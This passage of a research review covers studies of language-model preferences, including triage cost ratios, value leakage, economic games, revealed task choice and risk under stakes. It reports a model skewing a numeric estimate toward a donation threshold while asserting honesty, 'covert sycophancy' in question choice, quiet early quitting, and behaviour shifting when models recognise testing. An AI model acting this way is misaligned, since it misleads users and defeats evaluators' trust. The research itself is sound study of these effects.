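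A cost ratio can accurately describe how someone makes decisions even if it doesn't motivate them in other tasks. A doctor may weigh a missed emergency ten times as heavily as a needless referral and apply that weight to every patient. She won't necessarily write a better essay for a contest because a sponsor has promised to prevent some missed emergencies if she wins. The null result therefore doesn't refute the medical measurements, which have to be judged by how well they predict further medical decisions. It does count against treating exchange rates between lives as goals that a model pursues whenever it can.

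Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they measured do not serve as incentives. The last row of the table suggests a limit to this conclusion, because the writing was worse when success was tied to a harmful cause. In three of the four groups of outcomes, even the low-ranked ones saved lives, so most of the main comparisons were between two good outcomes. Safety training that discourages helping with harm could explain the drop in quality, even if models do not generally pursue the outcomes they prefer.

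Preferences seem to matter more when the model's answer selects the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, to break a tie between two of them at random. In the five model configurations with reported correlations, models more often picked the activities they had rated higher (correlations of 0.46 to 0.82). The link disappeared when the models could call a coin-flipping tool.

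In another test, a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. One response from Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised the estimate step by step to 36 million, and it included assurances that the estimate was honest. Most models showed some bias in this task.

Betley and colleagues also measured effort by telling models to send bitcoin to a recipient with a tool that always failed, then counting the attempts before each model gave up. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others. This exploratory result seems to be in tension with Zhou and Ackerman's, although they measured quality rather than persistence. A model could also quit early because of concerns about the recipient, without refusing outright.

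### Separating preferences from habits of choice

If a model behaves differently in two settings, its preferences may have changed, or it may have the same preferences but different decision-making habits. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and decision-making habits together. It studies three games in which a model and a scripted partner each receive 10 tokens a round for up to five rounds. In the *public goods game*, each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one token to the pair in total. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose money if their combined contributions are too small. In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

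The preference part of their model gives every result a utility:

U = {θ_m × [(1 − θ_a) × X + θ_a × Y] − θ_eq × |X − Y| + θ_env × E} / 10.

X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The parameter θ_m is the weight on money, θ_a is the share of that weight given to the partner's money, and θ_env is the weight on the environment. A positive θ_eq penalises a gap between the players. The absolute values of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env add up to 1.

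Five further parameters describe how these preferences turn into choices.

| Parameter | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Discounting, δ | Later rounds count for less than the current one |
| One-step planning, ω | Some decisions ignore later rounds altogether |
| Precision, β | Better actions are more likely, but not certain |
| Repetition, b | The model tends to repeat or avoid its last action |
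| Lapses, ε | Some choices are random |

Each round offers 11 actions, from 0 to 10 tokens. The probability of an action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/11,

where p_full and p_one are softmax probabilities with and without looking ahead, and both include precision and repetition. Suppose an action has a probability of 60 percent under full planning and 10 percent under one-step planning. If ω is 0.2 and ε is 0.11, the model takes that action 0.89 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.01 of the time, or 45.5 percent.

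These extra parts keep the fit from treating every mistake as a preference. A player who drains the shared stock may not care about the environment, or may have failed to look beyond the current round. Fitting all the parameters together allows for both explanations and reflects the uncertainty between them in the estimates, but the data may not be enough to distinguish them.

Abels and colleagues compared the games with 15 choice tasks, ten of them established in economics and psychology and five of them new. The tasks included dividing money with another person and giving up money to retire carbon permits. When given no instructions about what to value, all three language models they tested (versions of Gemma, Muse and Qwen) gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own in the choice tasks, but almost no weight in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the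 games.

The difference between the two estimates of θ_a can reverse a prediction. Suppose that each token contributed to the public goods game returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, and that only money matters. Contributing one token then changes the weighted total by −0.6 × (1 − θ_a) + 0.8 × θ_a, which is positive when θ_a is above about 0.43. A player would therefore contribute everything with the θ_a of 0.5 from the choice tasks, but nothing with the θ_a of zero from the games.

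Poor planning can't explain the whole gap, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. The choice tasks also involve only one or two motives at a time, whereas the games put several in conflict, which the models may handle differently. Some of the difference in environmental weight may arise because the choice tasks offer a recognisable benefit, a retired carbon permit, while the games express environmental effects in abstract units.

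Estimates from one game were more useful in another when Abels and colleagues gave the language models written personas with different priorities. They fitted all the parameters in one game and applied them unchanged to the other two. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the persona's intended preferences, and those from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. But much of this consistency could come from the personas. A model told to care only about its own money will probably do so in every game, which doesn't show that it has stable preferences of its own. The personas' effects also differed between games. When the instructions put all the weight on the environment, the average fitted weight on it was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the resource dilemma.

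### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most preference studies, the model's choice has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on the one they chose. The tasks were short and long versions of simple exercises, Quora-style questions, and professional assignments from 44 occupations.

The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious exercises, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Wang and colleagues call the pattern tedium aversion. An aversion to mistakes might also produce it, because a model can make many errors when converting 160 temperatures, while a metaphor has no wrong answer.

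The researchers let models write about anything they chose, then derived questions from those texts. Nearly every model's favourite Quora-style questions came from this set. Wang and colleagues describe this as a preference for leisure. But style may explain part of the result, because this was the only category of questions written by language models, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

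The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The penalty was 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. In ordinary use, a chatbot can't choose an easier question, so the same aversion might show up as a softened answer or not at all.

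For the professional assignments, the models preferred scientific and technical work to real estate and retail. The researchers stopped these responses after 300 tokens to save money, but the models weren't told this before they chose. Requiring the models to do the work they choose gives each choice a consequence, at least the text they must then produce. But none of the three experiments repeated the choices without requiring the work, so we can't tell whether the requirement changed what the models chose.

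### Higher stakes and realistic cases

People don't always behave in real situations as they do in imagined ones. *TPvG* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants could keep money by letting another person be hurt, and they kept significantly less when the pain was real than when it was hypothetical. A medical model's cost ratio might likewise change when the model acts as an agent, recognises that it is being tested, or gives an answer that a real patient depends on, but no published study appears to have tested any of these possibilities. Yamin and colleagues fitted their cost ratios to written cases. The evidence from other kinds of decision is mixed.

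In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made the same decision in 73 to 97 percent of moral dilemmas whether or not the prompt spelled out the consequences. The models would probably have changed some of their other decisions even if they had answered the same prompt twice.

Stakes had a clearer effect on gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed amount of money and an even chance of a larger or smaller amount. They looked for the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount at which a model is indifferent between the two options. For a gamble worth $10 on average, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent was about $9.50, or 5 percent less. For a gamble worth $10 million on average, it was about $8.5 million, or 15 percent less. Three other frontier models also became more cautious as the stakes rose,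 while two smaller open models didn't change.

The researchers then used tokens and told the models what the tokens would buy, such as extra computing power for an AI or $10 per token for a person. Eight of nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were towards the certain amount. Five models also took fewer risks on behalf of a person than on their own behalf, even when the tokens bought nothing. No one received the money or the computing power, so these results show only how the models responded to described consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between gambles may not predict what a model does as an agent.

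Their results suggest that a cost ratio may change with the stakes, but don't show in which direction. In a gamble, the cautious choice is the certain amount, but in triage, caution about the patient favours referral, while caution about giving medical advice favours deferral.

A separate problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Slama and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and say that its effect on their results is unclear. Wang and colleagues argue that it is less of a problem for their results than for most, because it is not obvious which task a model is supposed to prefer. That argument does not apply to clinical vignettes. A paragraph of symptoms followed by a request for one of four answers looks like an exam, and the model could easily guess that examiners would penalise missed emergencies. If it referred patients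 more readily for that reason, the fitted ratio would be too high for ordinary conversations.

Researchers could study these effects without putting anyone at risk, because a model responds only to the information it receives. They could replay full consultations, including the patient's own wording and follow-up questions, and compare the model's decisions with those it makes from tidy summaries of the same cases. They could also test the model as an agent by giving it a simulated tool that appears to call an ambulance. They would need to ask the model for the probability of an emergency in each version, since stakes can shift its beliefs as well as its threshold. If the ratio were 6 on the summaries but 3 with the ambulance tool, the threshold would rise from 14 to 25 percent. The model would then refer a patient with a 20 percent chance of an emergency in the written test, but would not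 call an ambulance for that patient when acting as an agent.
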